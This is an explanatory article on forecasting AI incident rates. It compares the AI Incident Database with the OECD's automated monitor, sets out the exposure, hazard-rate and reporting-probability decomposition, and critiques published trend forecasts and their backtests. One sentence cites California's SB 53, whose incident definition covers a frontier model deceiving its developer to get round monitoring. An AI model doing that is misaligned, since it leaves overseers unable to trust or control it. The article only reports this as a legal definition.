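# Forecasting AI incident rates: extrapolating past records or conditioning on deployment scenarios

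## What an AI incident rate is and two ways to forecast it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Examples include a driverless car hitting a cyclist, a chatbot feeding a user's delusions, and a fraudster cloning a daughter's voice to get money from her mother. An AI incident rate is the number of incidents in a given period or per unit of AI use. Regulators want forecasts of this rate to help them decide which reports to require and how many investigators to hire. Insurers want them because they have to price policies before losses occur.

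Nobody can answer how many AI incidents there will be in 2030 without first specifying which events count, what makes them one incident rather than several, whose use of AI is in scope, and which dates the count covers. Any of these choices can change the answer by a large factor, and two widely used public records of AI incidents show how large.

### The two records

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a news story or other document, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Under the database's editorial guide, an incident is an alleged harm or near miss to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors do not rule on whether every allegation is true. Each accepted event gets a numbered record, called an incident ID, and the editors attach the reports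 they find about that event.

Reports and incidents are therefore different units. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) lists over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports in the database. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the Collaborative's executive director, puts the number of reports at 6,173 by May 2026. Incident IDs had then reached a little under 1,500, so there were still about four reports per incident.

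The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), where software does the work that editors do at the AI Incident Database. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day concern AI.
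2. A small language model discards the events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to actual harm, hazards, where it plausibly could, and unrelated events.
3. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, and the most common label among the articles overrides the label of the event.
4. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest to the new one, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

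Articles published more than four days after an event tend to become a separate entry, so one long-running story can be counted more than once. The OECD says in one passage that this pipeline yields around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it yields 30. By September 2026, the OECD had listed about 17,048 in total.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, is the usual reference for annual totals. It reports that the AI Incident Database counted 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%; before 2022 the annual count had stayed under 100. It also reports that AIM's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. Twelve months at that average would total about 3,900 incidents, about eleven times the AI Incident Database's count for 2025. Stanford HAI attributes the difference to method.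 Human editors produce better records, but they work slowly and favour English-language media and prominent cases, while the automated pipeline reads many languages and picks up a wider range of incidents.

### Fixing the event, the unit, the population and the period

On 9 November 2026, a self-driving bus on a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck a stone wall. The city reported no injuries. The AI Incident Database lists the collision as Incident 1825. Under the OECD's definition, it is an incident if it harmed property and a hazard if it only could have. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the legal definitions. The collision probably doesn't count under the EU's AI Act, where a "serious incident" requires death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,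 a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which includes a frontier model deceiving its own developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. Regulators enforcing SB 53 and the AI Act would therefore need forecasts of largely different events.

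Deciding how many incidents to count is harder than deciding what kind of event qualifies. In Incident 1485 in the AI Incident Database, a woman in Guelph, Ontario, lost $14,000 to a cryptocurrency scam built on a fake video of a celebrity. In Incident 1585, an automated moderation system at Discord, the chat platform, reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. In Incident 1824, a Taiwanese fraud ring allegedly used voice-changing software on more than 20,000 people. The database counts each of these as one incident. That may suit a regulator who wants to know how many separate things went wrong, but an insurer who pays per victim could be off by four orders of magnitude. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, since there is no agreement on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, or on how to count harm that a single model spreads over many deployments.

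The population is the set of systems, users or firms whose incidents the forecast covers. According to MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The total therefore includes many deepfakes and is of little use to a company that insures delivery robots. The trend can also differ when the population is firms. In a survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database's total rose by more than half. Among the surveyed organisations that had incidents, however, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, according to Stanford HAI.

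A rate also needs a period, and each incident has two dates that could place it in one: the date it happened and the date it entered the record, which can be years later. Daniel Atherton's quarterly *AI Incident Roundup* summarizes new entries in the AI Incident Database. The issue for August to October 2025 covered 101 new IDs (Atherton, 2025). The next issue (2026) covered 108, the one for February to April 2026 covered 109, and the one for May to July 2026 covered 148. The database then added 210 more IDs in three and a half months, reaching ID 1828 by mid-November 2026.

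The editors have opened 467 IDs since the start of February 2026, but many describe older events, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. That figure is therefore not comparable with the 362 incidents reported for 2025. Atherton explains that a run of entries from Kosovo came about because he noticed election deepfakes there and then worked backwards through the local press. Because the editors keep adding older events, totals for past years keep changing, and a count for 2030 made in January 2031 will be smaller than one made two years later.

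A question that could be scored is "How many incidents with an event date in 2030, involving self-driving vehicles on public roads in the United States, will the AI Incident Database list on 31 December 2031?" This is clumsier than the original question, but two forecasters who give different answers to it will be predicting the same quantity.

### Exposure, hazard rate and reporting probability

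Three quantities determine how many incidents a record will show. *Exposure* is the amount of AI use in which harm could occur, in whatever unit fits: miles driven, conversations, hours of work by an AI agent. The *hazard rate* is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. (It has nothing to do with the OECD's "hazard", which is an event.) The *reporting probability* is the chance that an incident that happened gets noticed, published and entered in the record. Multiplied together, they give

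**expected recorded count = exposure × hazard rate × reporting probability.**

Aviation shows why it is useful to name the middle term separately. The AI Incident Database, which took aviation as a model, cites an 81-fold fall in fatalities per passenger mile since 1970. The number of deaths fell far less, because passenger miles grew enormously over the same period. The hazard rate is useful to someone deciding whether to board a plane, but an accident-investigation office has to plan its staffing around the number of accidents.

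The OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this share is not a hazard rate because its denominator is press coverage. Coverage of AI can double because of a stock-market boom while people use the technology as much as before.

The probability that an incident is reported depends on several steps, each with its own probability, and the incident goes unrecorded if any step fails. Even the people running a system may miss it. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That analysis covers only incidents that someone caught, at companies with strong reasons to look for them. If a fraud victim never learns that the voice on the phone was synthetic, the fraud won't appear in any AI record. Atherton says the AI Incident Database always captures a fraction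 of what happens, and no one knows how large that fraction is.

Suppose companies use AI agents to take customer bookings, and an agent occasionally charges someone for something they didn't order.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 200 million | 600 million | × 3 |
| Hazard rate (incidents per million conversations) | 2 | 1 | × 0.5 |
| Incidents that happen | 400 | 600 | × 1.5 |
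| Reporting probability | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Expected recorded count | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

Incidents per conversation halved, but customers used the agents so much more that total incidents rose by 50%. The number recorded in the database tripled, from 20 to 60. The recorded count alone cannot show which of the other quantities changed, because it would also have tripled if use and reporting had stayed flat and the agents had become three times as dangerous. Similarly, the real rise from 233 to 362 is equally consistent with use growing by 55% and nothing else changing, or with use doubling while the hazard rate fell by about a fifth.

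The actual count of incidents in a year can differ from the expected count. If incidents occur independently, a year with an expected count of 20 will have between 13 and 28 incidents about nine times in ten. This range is a *prediction interval*, and it accounts only for chance, with all three factors known exactly. Real incidents also cluster, as when one faulty update misfires for thousands of customers on the same day, which makes the range wider.

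Miles and conversations can't be added together, so a forecast for all AI has to apply the identity to each kind of use separately and then sum the results. The hazard rate also has to count incidents the same way the record does. If the record lists a fraud operation with 20,000 victims as one entry, the matching hazard rate is fraud operations per unit of exposure. A forecaster who uses victims per unit of exposure instead will greatly overestimate the number of entries, even with perfect data on everything else.

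### The two approaches

Forecasters can get to a number for 2030 along two routes, which differ in what they take as input.

A *trend-based forecast* extends the pattern of the past record, with time as the main input. The simplest version is the *persistence forecast*, which sets the next period equal to the last one. Using the AI Incident Database's figures, persistence gives 362 incidents in 2030, while repeating 2025's 55% growth every year gives about 3,300. Two annual totals are a weak basis for either forecast, and the published trend forecasts use longer series. The forecaster doesn't need to know the exposure, the hazard rate or the reporting probability, but must assume that their product will keep changing as it has so far. A *structural break* is a change after which the old pattern no longer holds, and a trend-based forecast gives no warning of one.

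A *scenario-conditioned forecast* starts from a *deployment scenario*, which is a stated future path for how much people use AI, what it can do, which safeguards surround it and who has to report what. The forecaster must use that path to assign a value to each of the three factors, including any that nobody has measured, and then multiply the values. The result is the number of incidents to expect if the scenario comes about. It doesn't include an estimate of how likely the scenario is.

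For the booking agents' third year, persistence gives a forecast of 60 recorded incidents, and another tripling gives 180. If use levels off at 600 million conversations, the hazard rate stays at one per million, and a new law raises the reporting probability to 50%, the expected recorded count is 300. If use levels off at the same number but there is no new law and better safeguards halve the hazard rate, the expected recorded count is 30. Actual incidents would number 600 in the first scenario and 300 in the second, so a tenfold difference in recorded incidents would reflect only a twofold difference in actual ones.

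Many real forecasts fall between these two types. An analyst might track incidents per mile for driverless cars and extend that trend. This hazard rate removes the growth of the fleet from the data, but the analyst still needs to estimate future miles to forecast the number of incidents. The whole forecast is trend-based if that estimate extends past mileage, but it is conditioned on a deployment plan if the estimate uses an operator's stated plan to put a certain number of cars in certain cities. Similarly, aviation's 81-fold improvement, if it took about fifty years, amounts to a fall of roughly 8% a year, but forecasting the number of deaths also requires a forecast of how much people will fly.

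The opposite mixture is at least as common. A forecaster writes a scenario for the fleet in 2030 and then multiplies its miles by last year's incidents per mile. This is a scenario-conditioned forecast that uses a persistence forecast for the incident rate. The forecaster may describe new cities and vehicle numbers in detail and still assume, without saying so, that cars in snow and heavy traffic will fail as often per mile as cars did in Phoenix.

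Most forecasts are easy to classify by what happens to them when a company cancels a large launch. A scenario-conditioned forecast changes immediately because the launch was one of its inputs, while a trend-based forecast stays the same until the next year's incident data come in.

Neither approach has much history in this field. Sidhu and colleagues, whose review appeared at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, call the analysis of AI incidents "nascent" and find that existing work mostly generalises about past cases or traces their causes. They treat forecasting mainly as the extension of historical trends, and note that incident forecasting is already established in epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping. Their open problems include which of those fields' methods will carry over to AI and how to forecast kinds of failure that have no precedent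 in the record. Mature high-risk industries also collect near misses systematically, which gives them far more events to learn from than accidents alone. AI has no widely adopted system for doing this, so forecasters work from accidents that reached the news.

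## Extrapolating from the incident record

A forecaster who has only a list of past counts can produce a forecast for 2030 in an afternoon. The work has five steps: choose a series, choose a form of growth, fit it, put an interval around the result, and backtest, which means running the method on earlier data only and comparing its forecast with what followed. The mathematics is not hard, but every step involves a choice, and some of those choices change the 2030 forecast by a factor of four while barely changing how well the curve fits the past.

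### The series and the form of growth

The forecast should use a series that its maintainers will still compile the same way in the forecast year, and that counts incidents by the date they occurred. Monthly data give twelve times as many points as annual data, but the number of new entries in the AI Incident Database each month depends heavily on what the editors were researching, as Atherton warns in his roundup for May to July 2026. A curve fitted to monthly entries would therefore partly reflect the editors' research schedule. Annual counts by event date avoid most of this problem but leave very few points.

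The version of the database that Elbashir, Kalupahana and Lübbers (2025) used for their own forecast had 98 incidents for 2022, 149 for 2023 and 215 for 2024. Here is what four simple rules make of those three counts:

| Rule | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence (repeat the last count) | 215 | 215 |
| Straight line | 271 | 564 |
| Growth that starts at 48% a year and fades by a fifth each year | 319 | about 990 |
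| Constant growth of 48% a year | 319 | about 2,240 |

The straight line misses the three past counts by at most 5 incidents, and the constant-growth curve misses them by at most 3. Counts of this size vary by 10 or 15 by chance, so these three are not enough to choose between the two, yet their forecasts for 2030 differ fourfold. The 2025 count would not have helped distinguish constant growth from fading growth either, since both rules give the same number for that year.

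The forecaster therefore has to choose the form on other grounds. Constant percentage growth makes sense while a technology is spreading, because the number of new users each year tends to be proportional to the number of existing users. It can't last, because eventually nearly everyone who would use the technology does. An S-shaped curve captures this by levelling off at a ceiling, but its early part looks almost exactly like constant percentage growth, so early data are little help in estimating the ceiling.

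### Fitting a count regression

The standard tool for yearly counts is *Poisson regression with a log link*. It assumes that

**log(expected count in year t) = a + b × t.**

Exponentiating both sides gives an expected count of eᵃ × (eᵇ)ᵗ, so the expected count changes by the same factor, eᵇ, each year. The software finds the a and b that make the recorded counts most probable, assuming that each count varies around its expected value according to the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. For the three counts above, b is 0.39 and eᵇ is 1.48, which gives the 48% in the table.

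Poisson regression has two advantages over fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the counts. It can include years with no incidents, even though zero has no logarithm, and it gives a year with 215 incidents more influence than a year with 4, whereas the straight-line fit weights them equally.

Its weak point is the scatter. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so a year with an expected count of 200 should land between about 177 and 223 nine times in ten. Real counts vary more than this, because incidents cluster and editors work in batches. The *negative binomial* distribution adds a parameter, α, to allow for it:

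**variance = mean + α × mean².**

With α at 0.02, the same expected count of 200 gives a range of about 150 to 255. Switching from one distribution to the other usually changes the central forecast little, but it can double the width of the interval.

A forecaster may also believe that growth changed pace at some point. A *hinge* term builds this in:

**log(expected count) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021).**

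The last term is zero up to 2021 and then grows by c each year, so the yearly growth factor is eᵇ before the hinge and e⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾ after it. This is a sensible way to keep slow early years from lowering the forecast, but it makes the whole forecast depend on the few years after the hinge. The forecaster has also usually chosen the hinge year by looking at the data, which makes the fit look better than it is.

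Recency weights have a similar effect. If each year counts for half as much as the one after it, even a long series carries only about as much information as three equally weighted years. The forecast responds faster to a real change in pace, but also to a single odd year.

### Exponential smoothing

Where the data are monthly, forecasters often use *exponential smoothing*, which doesn't fit one curve to the whole history. It keeps a running estimate of the current level and updates it each month:

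**new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × old level.**

This α is not the one in the negative binomial. It lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly older counts lose influence. At α = 1, the level is the latest count, which is the persistence forecast. At lower values, older months keep some influence, which shrinks by the same proportion each month.

A common extension also keeps a running estimate of the monthly change and adds it to the level for each future month. Because a trend extended for years becomes absurd, forecasters often damp it by multiplying the monthly change by a number φ slightly below 1 each month. Suppose the level is 300 incidents a month and the trend is 10 more each month. Five years ahead, the undamped forecast is 900 a month. With φ = 0.98 it is about 640, and with φ = 0.9 it is 390. These differences come only from the choice of φ, not from anything about AI.

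### Intervals and backtests

A forecast interval has to account for the scatter of counts around their expected value, the uncertainty in the fitted growth rate, and the chance that the assumed form of growth is wrong. Forecasters usually use software to simulate the first two. They draw thousands of plausible values for the curve's parameters, a and b, draw a count from each resulting curve, and report the range containing the middle 90% of the results.

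Uncertainty about the growth rate dominates long-range forecasts because the error compounds each year. Even if the scatter is purely Poisson and the growth rate stays constant, the three counts above only narrow annual growth to between 34% and 63%. Across that range, the expected count for 2030 runs from about 1,150 to about 4,300. The forecast also depends on the probability that growth stops being exponential, which can't be calculated from the same counts.

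A backtest forecasts past years one at a time, using only earlier data. The forecaster fits the model to data through 2021, forecasts 2022 and records the error, then adds the 2022 data, refits the model and forecasts 2023, and so on. They also run the same test on a simple rule, the baseline, because an error of 10% means little without the baseline's error for comparison.

Hindsight can spoil the test in two ways. A forecaster might fit the model to counts that nobody had at the time, because editors have since added late entries to the earlier years. A forecaster might also design the model after seeing the years that will test it. For example, someone forecasting 2022 from data that stop at 2021 would have had little reason to put a hinge at 2021, and would have had no later data to estimate the new slope.

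### A hackathon forecast for 2030

Elbashir, Kalupahana and Lübbers built their forecast in late 2025 for a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, and it won first place among more than 35 entries. They merged incidents from the AI Incident Database with MIT's labels for seven risk domains and counted them by year.

The forecast of yearly totals used Poisson regression with a hinge at 2021, a limited amount of extra curvature, and more weight on recent years. A further step prevented the forecast from dipping. Because the data for 2025 were incomplete, the count to date was scaled up using the share of a year's incidents that had usually occurred by the same month. The 90% intervals came from simulated futures with negative-binomial variation in growth.

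A second model, a logistic regression, divided each year's total among the risk domains. It gave extra weight to domains whose share had recently risen sharply, and moved all the shares partly towards their historical values and towards an equal split.

The median forecast was 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026, 628 for 2027, 907 for 2028, 1,318 for 2029 and 1,902 for 2030. It grows by 43% to 45% every year, so despite its complexity the total model is very close to the constant-growth rule in the table above. The 90% interval for 2030 was about 1,250 to 2,500. Elbashir and colleagues summarised this as a 6- to 11-fold increase within five years.

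In the summary, they overstate their result. They divided the ends of the 2030 interval by 215, which they describe as the figure for 2025, but in their table of results 215 is the count for 2024 and the median for 2025 is 302. From 302, the increase is about 4- to 8-fold. They also call the two ends the best case and the worst case, although one outcome in ten should fall outside a 90% interval even if the model is right.

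The breakdown by domain needs more caution than the total. Incidents of malicious use go from 83 in 2024 to 76 in 2025 and then to 691 in 2030. Socioeconomic and environmental harms jump from 4 to 20 in a single year. The recorded counts give no reason to expect that fivefold rise, which probably comes from the pull towards equal shares that lifts the smallest domains. Elbashir and colleagues call malicious use, misinformation and AI system failures the fastest-growing domains and recommend that policy concentrate on them. System failures rise from 42 in 2025 to 206 in 2030, but harms from people's relationships with AI systems, such as overreliance, grow proportionally faster, from 30 to 190.

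### How much the backtest supports it

Elbashir and colleagues backtested forecasts of the yearly totals for 2022, 2023 and 2024. Their baseline multiplied the average total of the previous three years by the average recent growth rate.

| | Recorded | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | off by about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 128 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 160 |
| Mean absolute error | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

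The model has the smaller average error over the three years, but only because of 2024. The baseline was closer in the other two years. Elbashir and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a model that does well when incidents surge is worth having. That is reasonable, but the evidence that this model does so comes from a single year.

The baseline was also easy to beat in a year like 2024. It averages the last three years, which reflects the level about two years before the forecast year, and then applies one year's growth, which closes only about half the gap. When incidents grow at a steady 48%, the baseline is barely above last year's count. A fairer comparison would be a rule that repeats last year's growth factor. For 2024 that rule gives 227, an error of 12, while the model's error was 11. For 2025 it gives 310, and the model gives 302. On this evidence, the hinge, the weights and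 the forced upward path added almost nothing to this simple calculation.

All three of the model's errors were underestimates. Three is a small sample, but this is what one would expect if incidents kept growing faster than a curve fitted partly to older, slower years.

The intervals have a worse problem, because Elbashir and colleagues validated their width on the same years they used to set it. They adjusted a setting for the uncertainty in growth until the intervals contained the recorded counts. At values near 0.60, the interval for 2023 missed the count. They settled on 0.686, where all three years fell inside, and described the result as well calibrated and slightly conservative. But the fit to those years is little evidence that the intervals will contain future counts.

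Even without the tuning, three years would be very weak evidence of an interval's coverage. An interval that covers 90% of outcomes would contain all three 73% of the time, and one that covers only 60% would still do so 22% of the time. That second probability would fall below 5% only after six straight successes, which with annual data means waiting until the end of the decade.

The backtest also covers only forecasts one year ahead, while the headline forecast is for 2030. Going from 302 incidents to between 1,250 and 2,500 in five years requires average annual growth of 33% to 53%. If growth averaged 20%, 2030 would have about 750 incidents, far below the interval. The slope after 2021 is based on little more than three complete years, and those years alone give a much wider range of 1,150 to 4,300, as shown above.

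Elbashir and colleagues state most of their assumptions. They forecast recorded incidents rather than all harm, treat reporting intensity as stable, and leave out future policy. They say that incidents would probably level off once AI reached full adoption, which their model cannot represent. They also note that one person compiled half of the reports in the database, so the trend they extend partly reflects how many hours that person worked.

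### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Persistence had clearly failed as a forecast by the autumn of 2025. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for all of 2024.

Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports a full-year count of 362 from Stanford HAI's index, so the median forecast of 302 was 17% too low. This comparison slightly overstates the error, because Stanford HAI's series has 233 incidents for 2024 and the hackathon data have 215. The merge with MIT's labels probably dropped incidents that had no label. Comparing growth rates avoids this mismatch. The model forecast a rise of 40%, and the published series rose 55%. By either measure, the forecast was too low for a fourth year running. Elbashir and colleagues had thought the forecasts were more likely to be too high in the domains that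 new EU rules affect most, because of the policies their model left out.

The gap has probably widened since, because late entries keep raising the 2025 count. Of the first 122 incidents in Atherton's list for May to July 2026, 37 are dated 2025. If Stanford HAI took its count before May, those entries alone raise the 2025 count to about 400, and the forecast falls a quarter short of that.

The median forecast for 2026 was 438 incidents, and it is too early to score. The AI Incident Database added 467 IDs between the start of February and mid-November, but many of them belong to earlier years. In the same list of 122, 72 are dated 2026. If that share holds for all 467, the database had roughly 275 incidents for 2026 by mid-November, plus any the editors logged in January. The share is probably higher in the autumn, when more of the year has passed, so 275 may be low.

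Late entries will add to the 275. The 2025 count was above the 2024 total at the end of October and had reached 362 by the time Stanford HAI published. The same proportional increase would take 275 to at most about 430. That is close to the forecast and doesn't refute it, but the estimate rests on one batch's mix of dates and one earlier year's pattern of late entries. There will be no usable 2026 total before the spring of 2027.

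An accurate forecast of the 2026 total would support the growth rate but wouldn't show what caused the growth. Help Net Security interprets the rise in recorded incidents as a sign that deployment is expanding, but more thorough searching by the editors would also increase the number recorded.

### Three paths for the OECD's monitor

The other published forecast uses the OECD's automated monitor. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca produced it in January 2025 as background to the question of how supervisors should choose among reports of AI risks when they receive more than they can investigate. They applied exponential smoothing to the monitor's monthly counts of incidents and hazards up to October 2024 and projected three paths to 2030. The monthly count passes 2,500 on the highest path, reaches about 1,000 on the middle one, and declines on the lowest.

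Exponential smoothing uses only the past values of the series. It has no term for the number of users, the spread of agents or a new safety law. Unless a forecaster adds such a term, the three paths they call scenarios reflect three assumptions about how fast a trend will fade, like the 900, 640 and 390 in the example above, rather than three different futures for AI. A regulator couldn't use them to work out what would happen if companies deployed twice as many agents, because no path corresponds to that event.

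A range from decline to more than 2,500 a month is also very hard to prove wrong, because the paths have no probabilities attached and almost any outcome will lie near one of them or between two. The monitor's average of 326 a month around the start of 2026 would have to grow by about 50% a year to reach 2,500 by the end of 2030, and by about 25% a year to reach 1,000. Neither rate is implausible given the recent growth of the AI Incident Database.

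A more basic obstacle to checking the forecast is that the OECD changed how it classifies news events almost as soon as the forecast's data ended. It used traditional machine-learning techniques until November 2024, when it switched to large language models and began to relabel older entries with them. Counts for every later month therefore come from a different method than the counts the forecast extends. The relabelling may even have changed the counts for the months that Cebrian and colleagues used as their starting point.

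The categories have kept changing since. By November 2026, the explanations attached to entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* referred to "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use" as well as the original three classes. Hazards had become a broad class, with entries from a single week including a German official's prediction that AI would cost 800,000 jobs over 15 years, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components, and Norway's limits on new data centres. Counts like these can rise because people are talking more about what AI might do, even if it goes wrong no more often.

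A forecaster also cannot recover a monthly rate by subtracting one running total from another. The OECD's monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was dated 14 September 2026, but about 17,048, nearly 600 fewer, when its newest entry was dated 16 September. By 10 November the total was about 18,935. The monitor was therefore adding roughly 690 entries a month if one starts from the first September total, or roughly 1,030 if one starts from the second. The higher rate would mean that the middle path's 2030 level had arrived four years early. But the drop in September shows that the total can change for reasons other than new events, so neither rate is safe to use.

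To score the forecast fairly, someone would have to apply the same smoothing to the relabelled counts up to October 2024 and compare the new paths with counts for later months, labelled the same way.

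## Checking what the record measures

The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% in 2025, and a forecaster needs to know why before projecting that rise forward. If people simply used AI more, growth will slow once most people who want AI have it. If the systems became more dangerous, a safety fix could reverse the trend. If editors and journalists got better at finding incidents, the count could keep climbing even as AI becomes safer.

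Public-health agencies have the same problem with case counts, which rise when a disease spreads but also when doctors test more people. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) uses three of the agencies' corrections: estimating the incidents that haven't been recorded yet, adjusting for exposure, and allowing for media attention. Each correction needs its own data and has its own sources of error.

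### The total for 2025 has already changed

In January 2026, the trade magazine Voice&Data reported 346 incidents for 2025, a figure that researchers at the news site Cybernews had taken from the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI later reported 362 for the same year, using the same database.

Late entries, different counting rules, or both could explain the gap of 16. Atherton's roundups show that the editors keep adding older events. Cybernews sorted the incidents by type and may have dropped some that didn't fit, or the two counts may have used different dates to assign incidents to years.

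The choice of date can reverse a trend as well as change a total by 16. Abraham and colleagues found that the expected count of self-driving incidents rose by 44% roughly every three years when they used the date of the incident, but fell when they used the date of the report.

An analyst can separate the two causes by applying one rule to two dated copies of the database, then applying two rules to one copy. For a trend forecast, it also helps to compare annual totals recorded the same length of time after each year ended. The 2025 total as it stood in January 2026 should be compared with the 2024 total as it stood in January 2025, because by January 2026 the 2024 total had had an extra year to grow.

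### Estimating the late entries

Epidemiologists call the standard correction *nowcasting*. It uses past delays to work out how complete a recent count is:

**estimated count = count so far ÷ share of incidents normally recorded by this age.**

If the database usually has 60% of a month's incidents after three months, and it has 30 at that point, the estimated total is 50. This correction for late reports matters most for the latest months, where it is also least reliable. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues multiply the latest month's count by up to five, so a single extra entry can add five incidents to the estimate.

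Nowcasting assumes that reporting delays stay the same. If the editors speed up and record 75% of incidents within three months instead of 50%, dividing by the old 50% gives an estimate that is 50% too high, and the faster work looks like a surge in incidents. Nowcasting also doesn't correct for incidents that are never reported.

Forecasters who want to predict a database's final total should use the delay between an incident and its entry in the database. Abraham and colleagues instead measure the time from an incident to the news report about it. For deepfakes since 2021, the median is one day, and 97.7% of incidents have a report within four months, so they correct only the last four months of data. But an editor may not enter an incident until long after the report appears, as with the many 2025 incidents in Atherton's list for May to July 2026.

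For self-driving vehicles, the mean reporting delay is 170 days. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted has a median of only about 17 days, so most reports come quickly and a few come years late. Their correction for vehicles stops at six months, but on that curve about 18% of reports take longer.

### Adjusting for exposure

The usual way to adjust for exposure is to add it to the count regression as an *offset*:

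**log(expected count in year t) = a + b × t + log(exposure in year t).**

The software estimates a and b as before but fixes the coefficient for exposure at one, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected count. Moving the last term to the left-hand side turns the equation into a model of incidents per unit of exposure, with eᵇ as its yearly growth factor. This factor measures growth in *recorded* incidents, so b also rises if journalists start covering a larger share of crashes.

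Mandatory reporting reduces that problem. The US road-safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, whether or not the press notices them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, count 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and estimate that the vehicles drove 57 million and 187 million miles in those years. Reports nearly doubled, but reports per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5.

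The mileage is the weak part of this calculation. To get the 2025 figure, Mengesha and colleagues scaled up the miles announced by Waymo, the largest operator. They had two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%, and used the average. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles with a 49% share and about 7.5 with a 68% share. Both are below 9.4, so the rate fell under either estimate, but the size of the fall depends on which is right.

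An offset also assumes that each new mile is as risky as the old ones. One check is to estimate a coefficient for log(exposure) and see whether it comes out near one. This check needs a long series in which exposure doesn't just rise steadily with time, and few AI series are like that.

The incidents and the exposure also have to cover the same population. Abraham and colleagues divided the AI Incident Database's vehicle incidents by the 23.4 million autonomous miles that companies drove in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per mile fell, and they conclude that wider deployment, rather than worse safety, accounts for the incidents. The federal crash reports show a change in the same direction. But chance could easily produce a fall this large (p = 0.27), and the incidents come from several states while the miles come only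 from California.

Deepfakes have no measure of use comparable to miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues use stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and bookmark projects with a star. They add up the stars of eight deepfake projects, halving each star's weight every two years. Cloning a voice on a commercial website adds nothing to this total. If the real use of deepfakes grows faster than the stars, the difference will appear in the regression as rising danger.

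### Allowing for media attention

Press interest affects how many incidents reach a record that relies on news reports. Abraham and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" on its blog, and four days later the Guardian ran a headline about a study that had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Readers of that article will be more likely to recognise the next fraud as a deepfake, and reporters more likely to write about it.

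To correct for this, the forecaster adds a measure of attention to the regression as a *covariate*, a variable whose effect the software estimates:

**log(expected count) = a + b × t + m × attention + log(exposure).**

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used worldwide Google searches for the word and added a term that lets growth speed up. An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the standard error is so large that the data are consistent with anything from a 15% decrease to a fourfold increase.

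A bigger difficulty is that incidents also cause searches. When fake images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, people looked up "deepfake" because of the images. The regression can't separate such searches from those that lead to more reporting, so it may remove real incidents along with the effect of publicity. Searches about AI in general would be a safer covariate, since a single deepfake scandal affects them less, but they would also measure less well how hard reporters are looking for deepfakes.

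Attention also shifts between kinds of harm. Booth reported that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those involving people's interactions with chatbots rose. Fewer people may have suffered discrimination, or editors may have found chatbot stories more interesting. A single covariate for "AI in the news" wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

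After all three corrections, Abraham and colleagues date a lasting rise in deepfake risk to March 2022, although the raw counts stayed near zero until 2023. The date holds up when they vary several of the model's settings. But without an independent count of deepfakes, nobody can check whether the early rise was real or a product of the corrections.

### Testing the record against mandatory reports

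Such a check is possible for self-driving cars in California. Companies that test there must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between July 2014 and February 2025. The database incidents are sparse, with none in 57% of the 128 months and no more than four in any month.

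The monthly counts in the two series were only weakly correlated from January 2019 onward. The correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for delays in news coverage, raised it only to 0.20.

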